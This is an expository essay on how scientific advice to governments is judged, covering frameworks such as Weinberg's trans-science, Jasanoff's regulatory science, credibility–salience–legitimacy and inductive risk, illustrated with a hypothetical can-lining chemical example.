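# Criteria for scientific advice to policy: technical quality and political usability

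## Scientific advice, its users and its uses

Scientific advice is scientific knowledge that experts have gathered, weighed and put into a form usable for public decisions. Ministers, regulators and parliaments ask for it on matters ranging from a food additive to a country's energy supply, and during epidemics and floods they need it within days. In *Brokerage at the science–policy interface*, Gluckman, Bardsley and Kaiser (2021) link its growth in the United States to defence technology and to President Eisenhower's appointment of a science adviser and an advisory committee in 1957. Other governments followed, and advice on health, the environment and new technology developed alongside military advice.

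*Principles and Structures of Science Advice* (Gluckman, Quirion and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two jobs that advisers do, evidence synthesis and brokerage. Synthesis means establishing the state of knowledge on a question, for instance by reviewing the literature. Brokerage means talking back and forth with officials to help them frame the question, explain how certain the science is, and spell out what it implies for their options. National academies of science are often good at synthesis but short of people for brokerage, which, according to the paper, limits their impact.

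Much advice leaves no trace. Gluckman and colleagues think conversations and comments often influence policy more than studies and reports do. Formal advice is easier to examine because it passes through what *The Evolution of Scientific Advice in EU Institutions* (Allegra, 2026) describes as institutional channels, where somebody commissions it, somebody vets it, and an official record often survives.

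### Research, lobbying and decisions

A scientific adviser answers a question raised by a decision that somebody has to make, whereas a researcher usually picks a question in the hope of finding something new. The adviser relies mostly on work that other people have published, so good advice may contain no new findings.

The line between advice and lobbying is harder to draw. A lobbyist starts from the outcome that a client wants and selects evidence to fit. The political scientist Roger Pielke drew a similar contrast among scientists, between the "issue advocate", who argues for one policy, and the "honest broker", who sets out the choices and what the evidence implies for each. Gluckman and colleagues consider advocacy proper for scientists, within limits, but unsuitable for an official adviser, whom all sides have to trust as neutral. *Making science count in government* is harsher, arguing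 that scientists who publicly call one policy option right begin to take the position of politicians and devalue the evidence they present. In practice, however, some official advisers, including the European Commission's, do make policy recommendations. They differ from lobbyists in having a public mandate and a duty to report evidence against what they recommend.

Policy decisions rest with the users of scientific advice. Under the UK government's *Principles of scientific advice to government* (2010), independent advisers must respect the government's democratic mandate and recognise that science is "only part of the evidence" ministers consider. In return, ministers should explain the reasons for their decisions publicly, particularly when they depart from the advice, and should normally meet a committee's chair before rejecting its view.

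The European Union has built this division into its food safety institutions. Until the 1990s the same bodies judged how dangerous a food was and decided what to do about it, and Allegra describes policymakers hiding behind their experts. After the outbreak of mad cow disease and other scandals, a 2002 law gave risk assessment, the scientific judgement, to a new European Food Safety Authority and left risk management, the decision about what to do, with the Commission.

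A government can reject its adviser's view and still act in line with the science. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Jaap van Dissel, director of infectious diseases at the Dutch public health institute RIVM, said that masks did very little to limit the spread of the virus. When the Dutch government recommended them indoors anyway, he called the choice political. The European Commission's *Trust as a Governance Challenge for Science-for-Policy Ecosystems* (2025) recounts the episode and faults Van Dissel for relying on conventional virology while new research on airborne particles was changing scientific understanding. A later, fuller assessment supported the use of masks.

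### Who gives the advice

A chief scientific adviser is a single senior scientist inside government. The British post dates from 1966, when the prime minister Harold Wilson appointed the zoologist Solly Zuckerman, according to the Institute for Government's *Government chief scientific adviser*. Angela McLean now holds it. Most British ministries also have their own chief scientific adviser. The UK government's *Guidance for government Chief Scientific Advisers and their Officials* (2025) makes these advisers responsible for ensuring that the evidence their departments use is "robust, relevant and high quality", which combines a scientific standard with a practical one.

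A standing committee spreads the job over several people. The European Commission first tried a single adviser, the microbiologist Anne Glover, but gave her few resources. Campaign groups objected that the post put too much power in one unaccountable person, and the Commission let it lapse in 2014. Its replacement, the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, is a committee of up to seven members who keep their university jobs and give the Commission 20 to 40 days a year. Allegra argues that the collective form suits the EU's way of making decisions and guards against one adviser's idiosyncrasies. SAPEA, a consortium of European academies, usually prepares a long evidence review, which the Group uses to write a shorter opinion with recommendations.

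Government research institutes have their own scientific staff and can produce data as well as opinions. The EU's institute is the Joint Research Centre, which began in 1957 as a nuclear research body and now employs thousands of scientists in fields from energy to consumer protection. Because it is a department of the Commission, its staff have easy access to policymakers, but its position also raises doubts about whether they can contradict the Commission when the evidence calls for it.

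International scientific assessments are organised expert reviews of existing research, written to inform policy in many countries at once. The best known come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Its authors evaluate published climate research and do not run new experiments for these reports.

### One finding, three readers

Suppose that university toxicologists feed pregnant rats a chemical used to line food cans. At a tenth of the dose that regulators consider harmless in rats, the offspring have slightly low levels of thyroid hormone. A common route for such a finding is to a journal's referee, then to a government's advisory committee on food chemicals, and then to a minister's office.

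| Reader | What the reader asks |
|---|---|
| Journal referee | Did the team assign the animals to groups at random? Did the people measuring the hormone know which group each animal came from? Were there enough animals? Could something else explain the drop? Is the result new, and does the paper claim more than the data support? |
| Advisory committee | Have other laboratories found the same thing? Does an effect in rats carry over to people? How much of the chemical do people swallow, and infants in particular? How sure can we be? Does any member have a financial interest in the answer? |
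| Minister's office | Do we have to act, and by when? Does the law allow it? What would replace the lining, and what would that cost? Who will object? Will manufacturers and parents accept that the committee was fair? |

The referee asks for a further statistical test and a more modest title, and the journal publishes the paper. The referee does not consider whether anyone eats from cans. The committee then finds four earlier studies, one that had a similar result and three that used only high doses. Its members conclude that the present limit may not protect infants and that they cannot yet quantify the risk. The minister's staff read this six weeks before a vote on packaging rules and discover that nobody has properly tested the only available substitute. They could accept all the committee's conclusions and still keep the limit, ban the lining for baby food only, or pay for a larger study.

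All of this can happen in good faith. Ministries have to combine scientific advice with legal, budgetary and political considerations, as the European Commission observes, and keep each policy consistent with the others.

The criteria also conflict with each other. Novelty helps the toxicologists get published, but a committee has reason to be wary of a result that nobody has repeated. A paper can respectably conclude that more research is needed, but this gives little help to an official with a vote in six weeks, for whom waiting is also a decision. And the committee could do impeccable work on whether the lining is harmful when the ministry needed to know whether the substitute is any safer.

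### What counts as use

Whether a government used a committee's advice depends on what "use" means. In a 1979 article, summarised in AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, the American sociologist Carol Weiss described seven meanings that people give to "using" research. Scholars now mostly work with a list of three that grew out of this literature.

Most people think of instrumental use, in which someone uses the advice to make a decision. For example, a ministry lowers a limit because a committee found the old one unsafe for infants. Weiss thought this happened only occasionally in social policy, usually on narrow, low-level questions.

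In conceptual use, advice changes how people understand a problem. No limit changes this year, but officials who read the committee's report start asking about low doses and infants whenever a new chemical comes up. Some years later they rewrite the testing rules without remembering why low doses worried them. Weiss called this enlightenment and believed that most social research influences policy in this way. Conaway, in *Carrie Conaway recommends Research for policy's sake*, an appreciation of an earlier Weiss article, also thinks conceptual use is probably far more common than instrumental use. Weiss warned, however, that wrong generalisations spread the same way as right ones, and that sensational findings can crowd out important ones.

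Symbolic use means citing advice to justify a position already taken. For example, a minister who promised a ban before an election may later cite a committee's report in parliament to defend it. The tactical version is commissioning a study to deflect criticism or delay a decision. Weiss wrote that research that finds "ready-made partisans" to fight for it has a better chance of affecting the outcome, and she did not dismiss these uses as misuse.

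These differences make use hard to measure. Counting changed decisions captures instrumental use but misses the officials who now think differently about low doses. Counting citations in policy documents cannot distinguish the minister with the election promise from a minister whom the report persuaded, because both cite it. Interviews can detect conceptual use, but only where officials remember the source of their ideas. One report can also serve all three purposes in the same ministry. SAPEA's *Making sense of science for policy under conditions of complexity and uncertainty* (2019) argues that there are no objective criteria for the success or failure of advice. Researchers can measure participants' satisfaction or record which policies changed, but whether a given change counts as success remains a matter of judgement.

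### Technical quality and usability

The referee's questions and those of the minister's office reflect two standards. Technical quality is how sound a piece of work is by scientific standards such as valid method, reproducibility and an honest statement of uncertainty. SAPEA holds that methodological rigour remains the most important means of judging scientific insights. Usability is how well advice fits a decision in its question, timing, form, feasibility and political acceptability. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, is referring to usability when it asks that advice in a crisis be "relevant, timely, trusted and actionable". The advisory committee has to meet both standards at once. Some theorists instead distinguish between credibility, salience and legitimacy.

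Weiss's account of instrumental use suggests how much may hang on usability. For commissioned research to settle a decision directly, she argued, an "extraordinary concatenation of circumstances" has to occur, and AcaWiki sets out her list:

- The decision is well defined.
- Identifiable people have the authority to make it.
- The issue turns at least partly on information.
- Someone has worked out what information the decision needs.
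- The research supplies it in terms that match the choice.
- The findings are clear-cut, unambiguous, firmly supported and powerful.
- They arrive while the decision-makers are wrestling with the issue.
- The decision-makers understand them, and they do not run against strong political interests.

Only the sixth condition concerns the strength of the research, and only its phrase "firmly supported" clearly describes technical quality. A sound study of an uncertain subject will often be ambiguous, and should be. The other seven conditions describe the decision, the people making it, or the fit between the research and what they need. Weiss was arguing from experience rather than measurement, and she was writing about social science, which she considered less authoritative than the natural sciences. Still, her argument makes it risky to assume that better science alone will lead to more use.

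Two questions follow. The first is which criteria actually decide whether officials use advice, and for which kind of use. The second is which criteria governments, companies and critics apply to the bodies that now advise on AI. These bodies include the AI safety institutes, which are state-backed technical organisations that test advanced models and inform government.

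## Frameworks that give advice its own criteria

Since the early 1970s, scholars have proposed several sets of criteria for judging scientific advice. These differ partly because they have different starting points, which lead to different views of when advice has failed. The physicist Alvin Weinberg started with the questions that officials put to scientists. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, started with the conditions in which regulators' scientists work, and later authors started with the people who have to believe and accept the advice.

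### Questions that science cannot answer

Weinberg (1972) argued in *Science and Trans-Science* that many policy disputes turn on questions of fact that can be put to science but that science cannot answer. Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a centre of American nuclear research, called these questions trans-scientific. He was objecting to the idea, which people often assume, that a policy dispute splits neatly into a scientific part and a political part. On that view, scientists say whether a new aircraft would cause skin cancer, and politicians decide whether to build it.

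Weinberg's main example was the effect of very low doses of radiation. Experiments at high doses had shown that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the mutation rate in mice. A dose of 150 millirems, close to the yearly exposure that standard-setting bodies then accepted, is about one two-hundredth of that. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirems would raise the mutation rate by half a per cent. Weinberg reported that testing this directly at the usual 95 per cent confidence level would take about eight billion mice. The number is so large because mutations are rare and random variation can mask a small increase. In a count of 40,000 mutations, chance alone typically shifts the total by about 200, or half a per cent. Even at a 60 per cent confidence level, the experiment would need 195 million mice. Weinberg considered the indirect evidence about low doses suggestive rather than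 definitive.

Cost is only one reason why science may be unable to answer a question. Engineers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident by combining the failure rates of components, but they cannot prove that they have thought of every way a reactor can fail. Directly measuring a chance of one in ten million per reactor per year would mean running something like a thousand reactors for ten thousand years. In the social sciences, people vary too much. During the Cuban missile crisis, for example, President Kennedy had to guess what one man, Khrushchev, would do. Weinberg also included choices about which research deserves support among the questions science cannot answer, because they depend on what is valuable rather than what is true.

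Weinberg wanted a different procedure for each kind of question, and illustrated this with a dispute over supersonic airliners. Scientists could settle among themselves whether more sunlight causes more skin cancer. The effect of engine exhaust on the ozone layer was less certain, so he thought it might help to hold a formal hearing where opposing experts were cross-examined. Deciding whether to build the aircraft, given the evidence and the cost, was a matter for politics.

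Under this scheme, an adviser's most important duty is to make clear where science ends, and an adviser who presents an opinion on a trans-scientific question as a scientific finding fails in it. Weinberg saw this failure on both sides of a bitter argument over low-level radiation. Neither the critics John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin nor most of their opponents would admit that the question was unresolvable.

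A letter in the journal Minerva, also headed *Science and Trans-Science*, welcomed the idea but pointed out that Weinberg had mixed questions that science can inherently never answer with questions it cannot answer yet because knowledge is limited. If an adviser wrongly puts a question in the first group, the ministry has no reason to pay for research that might answer it. Technology can also bring a question closer to what science can settle. Weinberg noted that engineers had learned to build reactors that emitted a hundredth or less of the permitted radiation, which brought emissions much closer to a level that all scientists could agree was safe.

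### Deadlines, courts and critics

Even where science can answer a question, the people doing the work for a regulator face unusual conditions. Jasanoff described these in her book *The Fifth Branch* (1990), where she contrasted "regulatory science" with ordinary research science. The phrase was not entirely new. As Nerlich (2014) recounts, Mark Rushefsky had discussed regulatory science in a 1986 book on cancer policy, and Liora Salter had written about "mandated science" in 1988. Jasanoff's contribution was a systematic comparison, which runs roughly as follows:

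| | Research science | Regulatory science |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Original and significant findings | Findings that bear on a policy |
| Deadline | Open-ended | Set by law or political pressure |
| Product | Published papers | Studies and data analyses, many of them unpublished |
| Who holds it to account | Other scientists | Legislatures, courts and the media |

A regulator facing a deadline often has to accept or reject an unclear result, and either choice may be wrong (philosophers call this inductive risk). Regulatory studies also have to meet different standards from journal papers. They often have to follow an approved protocol, which helps a court compare them but gives a journal editor little reason to publish them. A paper that impressed every referee may still not meet a legal test of sufficient evidence.

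Jasanoff argued that regulators should aim for "serviceable truth". By this she meant knowledge that scientists find acceptable and that supports a reasoned decision. It should also assure people exposed to a risk that officials have not sacrificed their interests to an impossible demand for certainty. On this view, a regulator can fail either by relying on weak studies or by waiting for perfect ones.

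The contrast is less sharp in practice. An advisory committee often relies on published research, so it has to apply regulatory standards to work that researchers designed to meet other standards. In the can lining example, the toxicologists chose their doses to produce an interesting result, since nobody had asked them for doses that would help set a legal limit.

Jasanoff's comparison does not address what happens when the people holding a study to account disagree. Clark and Majone (1985) examined this disagreement in *The Critical Appraisal of Scientific Inquiries with Policy Implications*. They argued that the right criteria depend on the critic's role, which may be that of the scientist who did the work, a peer, the sponsor, a policymaker or a public interest group. Critics may also look at different stages of a study, such as its inputs, how the team carried it out, or its outputs.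 A peer tends to ask whether the evidence supports the conclusions. A sponsor is more likely to ask what the study cost and whether anyone used it, while a public interest group is more likely to ask whether the team listened to people outside the ministry.

Behind these many questions Clark and Majone saw four general criteria:

- **Adequacy:** the work meets the standards of its craft and avoids the known pitfalls of its methods.
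- **Value:** the answer is worth having, whether to a scientific field or to somebody with a problem to solve.
- **Effectiveness:** the work helps people to deal with the policy problem, for example by improving the debate about it.
- **Legitimacy:** the people concerned accept its authority, for instance because it followed a procedure that they regard as proper.

A study can meet one of these criteria and fail another. A flawless study of a trivial question is adequate but has little value, and a valuable study may have no effect because the ministry cannot understand it. Critics can also interpret the same criterion differently. A statistician may judge a study's adequacy by its choice of test, while an official may consider it inadequate because it addressed the wrong problem.

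The scheme has no rule for combining the verdicts, so if peers approve of a study and campaigners reject it, somebody has to decide whose judgement should count for more. But the scheme makes it harder for one group of critics to present its own criteria as the only ones.

### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

William Clark later helped to develop a framework that pays less attention to professional critics and more to users. In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002), Cash, Clark and colleagues argue that scientists and scholars had concentrated too much on making information believable. They define three qualities that users look for:

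- **Credibility:** the user perceives the information as scientifically plausible and technically adequate.
- **Salience:** the information is relevant to the user's choices, which includes arriving at the right time and on the right scale.
- **Legitimacy:** the user perceives the process as unbiased and fair, with proper regard for the values and concerns of the different parties.

They explain why each quality is needed by gradually complicating an imagined situation. At first, one scientist advises one decision-maker. The scientist has to know what the decision is about, or the advice will be irrelevant. Then a second scientist gives conflicting advice, and the decision-maker has to work out whom to believe. Finally, more decision-makers with different interests become involved. They will want to know who chose the questions and whether anyone considered their concerns.

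Few users can check the science themselves, so Cash and colleagues say people often judge credibility "by proxy", looking at who took part, whether the organisation has been right before, and whether scientific reasoning or somebody's interests seem to have driven the result. The same report can therefore be credible to one audience and not to another. State officials may trust a groundwater survey because the state's best geologists wrote it and other experts reviewed it, while local landowners may distrust it because they think the geologists do not understand conditions on their land.

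The authors also claim that each quality has a threshold, and that a report that falls below it on any one quality is likely to have no effect, however well it does on the others. For example, a believable and fairly produced report may go unread because it answers a question that no official has. The thresholds can differ between issues and shift over time.

The other claim is that improving one quality often damages another. If scientists invite officials to help choose the questions, the answers will probably be more relevant, but outsiders may suspect that politics has influenced the science. Keeping officials out protects credibility but reduces salience. Inviting many more groups can make the process fairer but change the question so much that it no longer interests the official who asked it. A European Environment Agency workshop report from 2001 describes a similar problem with an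 assessment's scope. A broad assessment can lose credibility because it combines fields of unequal maturity, such as atmospheric physics and scenario analysis, while a narrow one can miss something important. In one European study, the cost of reducing acid pollution looked much higher when analysts left out the benefits for the climate.

Cash and colleagues also describe cases in which a single step improves all three qualities. For example, adding scientists from developing countries to an international assessment may bring in missing knowledge, raise more relevant questions and give those countries a reason to regard the process as their own.

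The framework rests on an assumption about how governments make decisions, and Clark, Mitchell and Cash (2006) set out the alternatives in *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*. If policymakers carefully compare the costs and benefits of every option, they should welcome new information, and a sound report that answers a clear question may be all they need. Many scholars think instead that policymakers have little time, rely on rules of thumb and settle for an option that is good enough. In that case, scientists and officials may have to work out the question together over several rounds, so the quality of their exchanges matters as well as that of the report. Scholars of international relations add that legitimacy matters because a government may assume that other governments produce information to manipulate it, and so discount even good science.

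The framework has since become close to standard. Oliver and Pearce write in *Under what conditions is science considered relevant and authoritative in policymaking?* that the perceived salience, credibility and legitimacy of evidence "determine whether it is used". The original work does not support so strong a claim. Cash and colleagues wrote that the three "seem to be critical determinants" of how effective such systems are. They relied on a literature review, workshops with practitioners and comparisons of cases in four areas, including water management in the American Great Plains and El Niño forecasting. Such comparisons can suggest why one body did better than another but cannot show how much each quality contributed.

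### Standards for both science and politics

Peter Weingart and Justus Lentsch, who worked together on scientific advice at a Berlin academy of sciences, use two criteria. Epistemic robustness means that advice withstands scientific challenge. Political robustness means that it is acceptable and workable in politics. Advice has to meet both criteria, so a recommendation that no government could carry out fails even if the science behind it is excellent.

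Advice can be politically robust without telling ministers what they want to hear. The IAB, the research institute of Germany's Federal Employment Agency, asks in its guidelines for advice that is "scientifically appropriate and workable within the political process", but does not require recipients to approve of it. Advisers should connect with the recipients' thinking and take account of the positions in the political debate, and recipients should at least be able to recognise the underlying findings as valid. A labour minister might dislike a report that finds a training scheme useless but still be able to work with it if it addresses the scheme's aims and describes alternatives.

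In *The Politics of Scientific Advice* (2011), Lentsch and Weingart rely on the design of advisory organisations to achieve both kinds of robustness.

An outsider can rarely check every report, but can check how an advisory body works. The two recommend that advisers keep some distance from their clients, draw on several disciplines and points of view, and be open about their procedure and results. This approach works only if good procedures usually produce good advice, which the design cannot guarantee.

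Justin Parkhurst's work starts from medicine, where researchers rank studies by an established "hierarchy of evidence". *What constitutes good evidence for public health and social policy making* (Parkhurst and Abeysinghe, 2014) describes studies near the top as having large, representative samples, controlling for bias and outside influences, and varying one thing at a time. These features make sense for a doctor who wants to know whether a drug works.

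A ministry usually needs to know more than a trial can show. If it is considering a tax on sugary drinks, a trial might show how much less people drink when prices rise, but not whether the public would regard the tax as fair. A well-run opinion survey is better evidence of that, even though it ranks below a trial. Trial results may also not hold elsewhere, because social policies depend on local conditions more than most drugs do. Some policies are also hard to test in a trial, so a ministry that insists on trials may prefer leaflets in schools to a change in tax law only because researchers can assign leaflets at random.

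Parkhurst and Abeysinghe propose appropriateness as the standard for policy. Appropriate evidence addresses the concerns at stake in the decision, takes a form that helps with them, and applies where the policy will operate. Its technical quality still matters, but is judged by the standards for that type of evidence, so a survey needs good sampling rather than a control group. Parkhurst has since distinguished technical bias from issue bias. Technical bias means breaking the rules of good scientific practice, for example by picking out favourable studies. Issue bias means using evidence in a way that shifts the debate towards some concerns and hides others, which a government can do even when its use of evidence is free of technical bias.

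Officials might dismiss an inconvenient trial as inappropriate. Critics can use Parkhurst's scheme to challenge that dismissal only if the ministry has said beforehand which concerns matter to it. Otherwise the ministry can choose its concerns to suit the evidence it likes.

### One report and two verdicts

Different frameworks can lead to different judgments of the same advice. In the can-lining example, the committee warned that the current limit may not protect infants, but it could not yet quantify the risk, and nobody had properly tested the only substitute.

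This is good advice by Weinberg's standard because the committee reported what the studies support and stated their limits. Researchers cannot ethically feed the chemical to infants to test its effects, and an effect as small as the one in rats would be hard to detect in a population exposed to many other things.

The report may well fail by the standard of Cash and colleagues. The minister's staff probably find it credible, but it gives them no figure to write into the packaging rules and no information about the substitute. If it falls below the threshold for salience, they are likely to put it aside.

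Now suppose the committee tries to be more helpful. It divides the lowest dose that affected the rats by a hundred, a customary safety factor, and publishes the result as the safe dose for infants without mentioning that the factor is a convention. The staff now have a number they can use. Their trust in the committee may not suffer either, because few of them could spot the problem, and credibility in this framework depends on what users perceive. Weinberg would reverse his verdict, since the committee has presented a judgement about how much caution is enough as if it were a measurement.

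Cash and colleagues partly defend themselves by noting that credibility changes over time, as users find out whether the scientists were right. Users find out about a weather forecast within days, but they may never find out about a trans-scientific question, because nobody can measure the outcome. Perceived credibility is therefore least reliable as a guide to technical quality where Weinberg's warning applies most. The committee could satisfy both standards by publishing the number and explaining which part comes from the rat data and which from convention.

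### Ambiguous terms

Heink and colleagues (2015), in *Conceptualizing credibility, relevance and legitimacy*, find all three of the framework's terms ambiguous ("relevance" is their word for salience). The original definitions support this, because credibility and legitimacy overlap. Cash and colleagues define legitimacy partly as the perception that a process is unbiased, but they also say that people judge credibility by whether interests or science decided the result. If an official tells an interviewer that "industry ran that committee", a researcher could record this as a lack of credibility, legitimacy or both. Two researchers could therefore study the same case and report different trade-offs.

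It is also unclear what has these qualities. The definitions attach credibility to information and its sources, and legitimacy to a process. A reader may trust the organisation that wrote a report, doubt this particular report and know nothing about the process that produced it.

Defenders of the framework can reply that some of this variety is intended. Cash and colleagues call the three qualities attributions, meaning judgements that particular people make by their own standards, and they expect a member of Congress and a farmer in Zimbabwe to judge differently. Researchers can deal with much of the ambiguity by stating who is judging what. Cash and Belloy (2020) also tentatively conclude, in *Salience, Credibility and Legitimacy in a Rapidly Shifting World of Knowledge*, that the framework still helps amid digital change, demands for equity and a "post-truth" climate. However, Cash was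 assessing his own framework, and a set of terms can be useful for planning a project without being precise enough to explain why it succeeded.

The claim about thresholds is harder to defend. Cash and colleagues say that their point is "not where the thresholds are, but simply that they exist". Unless the thresholds are specified, almost any outcome fits the claim. If a ministry ignores a report, an analyst can usually find some quality on which the report was weak and say that it fell below the threshold. To test the claim, a researcher would have to measure what users think of a report before finding out whether they use it.

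### Whether anyone can measure the quality of advice

Holger Bähr raised a more general objection in a 2017 article in the German journal *Leviathan*, arguing that nobody can measure the quality of advice, even with clear criteria. The IAB published an English summary of his argument in 2018.

Bähr accepts that advice has to be appropriate both scientifically and politically. Measuring this would require an indicator for each. Scientific appropriateness is hard to measure because scientific knowledge is uncertain. Findings are provisional, a study may have missed the real cause of an effect, and two teams using correct methods can get different results. Advice that later turns out to be wrong may therefore have been the best available when the adviser gave it.

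On the political side, advice has no single agreed purpose. Governments use it symbolically as well as to solve problems, and what counts as a problem depends on values. For example, people disagree about how much inequality is too much. Bähr concludes that a uniform score would provide only "fictitious objectivity" and do more harm than good.

The IAB responded by trying to secure quality in advance. After discussions and two staff surveys, a working group settled on five principles. The institute publishes the knowledge behind its advice, has colleagues review drafts for soundness and clarity, and trains its advisers in how politics works. It also agrees with the client beforehand on the scope and timing of each assignment, and holds regular talks with clients outside specific assignments.

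The argument from uncertainty does not fully support Bähr's conclusion. Weather forecasters also work with uncertain knowledge, yet anyone can check whether it rains on about 70 per cent of the days for which they forecast a 70 per cent chance. Advisers who state probabilities on many similar questions could be checked in the same way. Much advice concerns a single decision and contains no probabilities, so it could not be checked like this, but the obstacle is a lack of suitable cases rather than uncertainty itself.

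Ambiguous goals are a more serious obstacle, although the IAB's practice suggests a way to reduce the ambiguity. Once an adviser and a client have agreed on a question, a deadline and a form, an outsider can check whether the advice met them. This works less well if the client has a purpose they would rather not write down, such as delaying a decision.

Measuring influence would not solve the problem. Clark and colleagues initially defined an assessment's influence as its ability to lead governments to policies and behaviour they would not otherwise have adopted. A researcher can investigate this, at least in principle, by asking what would have happened without the report. But a bad report can change a policy, and a good one can leave it unchanged by confirming that it is right.

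If Bähr is right that nobody can measure the quality of advice, then nobody can show that following the five principles improves it. The institute could still test narrower claims, such as whether internal review catches errors or whether officials understand a revised report better than the first draft.

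## Arguments over whether technical and political criteria can be separated

Weinberg's scheme and the EU's food law both depend on scientists being able to finish their part of the work and then hand over to politicians. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether this is possible, and the answer affects who should judge advice. If technical and political criteria can be kept apart, scientists can assess the science and leave the rest to officials and voters. Otherwise, reviewers who assess only the science may miss political choices made within the research.

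### The value-free ideal

Defenders of separation usually hold some version of the value-free ideal, which Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, defines as the view that moral and political values should play no part in justifying scientific findings. Carrier (2021), in *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, explains that a society may still choose research topics because they are useful, and politicians may decide what to do with the results. Scientists may also rely on "epistemic" values such as precision and predictive power, which describe good knowledge rather than a good society. But a toxicologist's feelings about the packaging industry should not affect whether she judges a can lining to be harmful.

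The main argument for the ideal is democratic. Betz holds that elected institutions, not a handful of experts, should set a society's goals. If the toxicologist demands less evidence of harm because she dislikes the industry, her preference influences the law although nobody voted for it, and few voters could detect it. The same applies to private decisions, such as a parent's choice of baby food. Stamenkovic (2023), in *Straightening the 'Value-Laden Turn'*, gives two further reasons for the ideal, protecting the truth of scientific knowledge and preserving public trust. He thinks critics of the ideal have not dealt with these reasons properly. He asks scientists to minimise the influence of outside values, since excluding them completely may be impossible.

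Carrier describes a case that shows why people worry about political influence on research. In 2012 Gilles-Éric Séralini, a long-standing campaigner against genetically modified crops, reported that rats fed modified maize for two years had more cancer. Critics replied that the standard protocol required groups five times as large, and that this strain of rat was likely to get cancer anyway. Carrier suspects that Séralini's politics influenced the study's design.

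Some advisory bodies strictly separate technical questions from political ones. In 2001 the German Radiation Protection Commission considered whether long-term use of mobile phones was dangerous. It was willing to say whether known causal processes or epidemiological results pointed to harm, but it refused to recommend a lower radiation limit as a precaution because it regarded the desirable level of protection as a political decision.

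### The argument from inductive risk

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists cannot follow this ideal. He did not rely on the familiar points that scientists choose their topics and have human prejudices, which he considered weak. His argument concerns inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim, and it has five steps:

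1. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their job.
2. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely.
3. A scientist therefore has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
5. Deciding how bad a mistake would be is a value judgement, so scientists make value judgements in the course of doing science.

For example, people should want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously asked themselves that question.

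### How likely harm has to be

Some arithmetic makes the fourth step precise. It applies the rule of choosing the action with the best expected result, which Jeffrey (1956) calls the Bayes criterion in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*.

Let p be the probability that the can lining harms infants at current exposure levels. The ministry can ban the lining or wait. Banning a harmless lining is a false alarm, with loss C_false. Leaving a harmful one on the market is a miss, with loss C_miss. Both losses are measured against the outcome of the right decision, which has zero loss.

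- The expected cost of a ban is (1 − p) × C_false.
- The expected cost of waiting is p × C_miss.

A ban is better when (1 − p) × C_false is less than p × C_miss. Adding p × C_false to both sides and then dividing by the sum of the two costs gives the rule:

**p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)**

Suppose the committee puts p at 0.2, and count the cost of a false alarm as 1.

| | A miss costs nine times as much | A miss costs the same |
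|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1 | 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5 |
| Expected cost of a ban | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 |
| Expected cost of waiting | 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 |
| Better decision | Ban | Wait |

Two ministers who agree completely about the science can therefore make opposite decisions without either reasoning badly. Jeffrey gives an example with the same numbers as the right-hand column. A skater thinks the ice on a lake is four times as likely to hold as to break, so the probability of a soaking is 0.2. If the soaking would be as bad as the skating would be good, the skater should go. If the soaking would be nine times as bad as the skating would be good, the skater should stay on the bank.

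The rule is a simplification because it assumes that there are only two options and that infants' health and manufacturers' losses can be measured on one scale. A ministry that can pay for a larger study has a third option, which may be better than both. But any regulator with incomplete evidence has to weigh these two errors, which writers on AI policy call the "evidence dilemma".

The threshold applies to the probability that the lining is harmful, given all the evidence. It is easy to confuse with a significance level, the cut-off (often 5 per cent) at which researchers call a result statistically significant. A significance level sets the share of harmless linings that a test will wrongly flag as harmful. Converting one to the other requires knowing how common harmful linings are and how often the test detects them.

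If a laboratory tests 1,000 chemicals, 100 of them harmful, at the 5 per cent significance level and detects 80 per cent of the harmful ones, it gets 80 correct alarms and 45 false ones. A chemical that sets off the alarm then has a 64 per cent probability of being harmful. If only ten of the 1,000 are harmful, the laboratory gets eight correct alarms and about 50 false ones, and the probability falls to 14 per cent. A ministry that considers acting on a false alarm as bad as ignoring a correct one should act on an alarm in the first case but not in the second, although the significance level is the same in both.

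Rudner himself blurred this distinction when he wrote in a footnote that someone working at the 5 per cent level will be wrong once in twenty times. In these two examples, 36 and 86 per cent of the alarms are false. The same confusion can also lead to missed harms. A small study may find nothing significant and still leave the probability of harm above 0.1, which would be enough to justify action by a ministry that considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm.

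### Borderline tumours

Douglas (2000) explains in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that the consequences of errors should still influence the choice of significance level. In a given experiment, a stricter level produces fewer false alarms but more misses. In toxicology, false alarms tend to lead to too much regulation, which costs industry money, and misses tend to lead to too little, which harms people's health. Using more animals would reduce both errors, but a two-year cancer study with only 200 rats cost about 3 million dollars in the 1990s.

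Douglas also extended Rudner's argument to earlier stages of research. Her main example is a 1978 study in which Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant. Regulators relied heavily on the study when they set dioxin limits. Pathologists have examined the same rat liver slides at least three times, for the original study, for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and for the paper industry in 1990, and they counted a different number of tumours each time. The seven pathologists in the 1990 count disagreed on how to classify some of the slides and decided by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after that count.

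A pathologist will probably miss some cancers by classing every borderline slide as harmless, and raise some false alarms by classing every one as cancer. Hiding from the pathologist which rats received dioxin would normally help, because mistakes would then fall on treated and untreated rats alike. This could not fully work here, because the two higher doses also caused visible liver damage, and most of the borderline cases came from rats given those doses.

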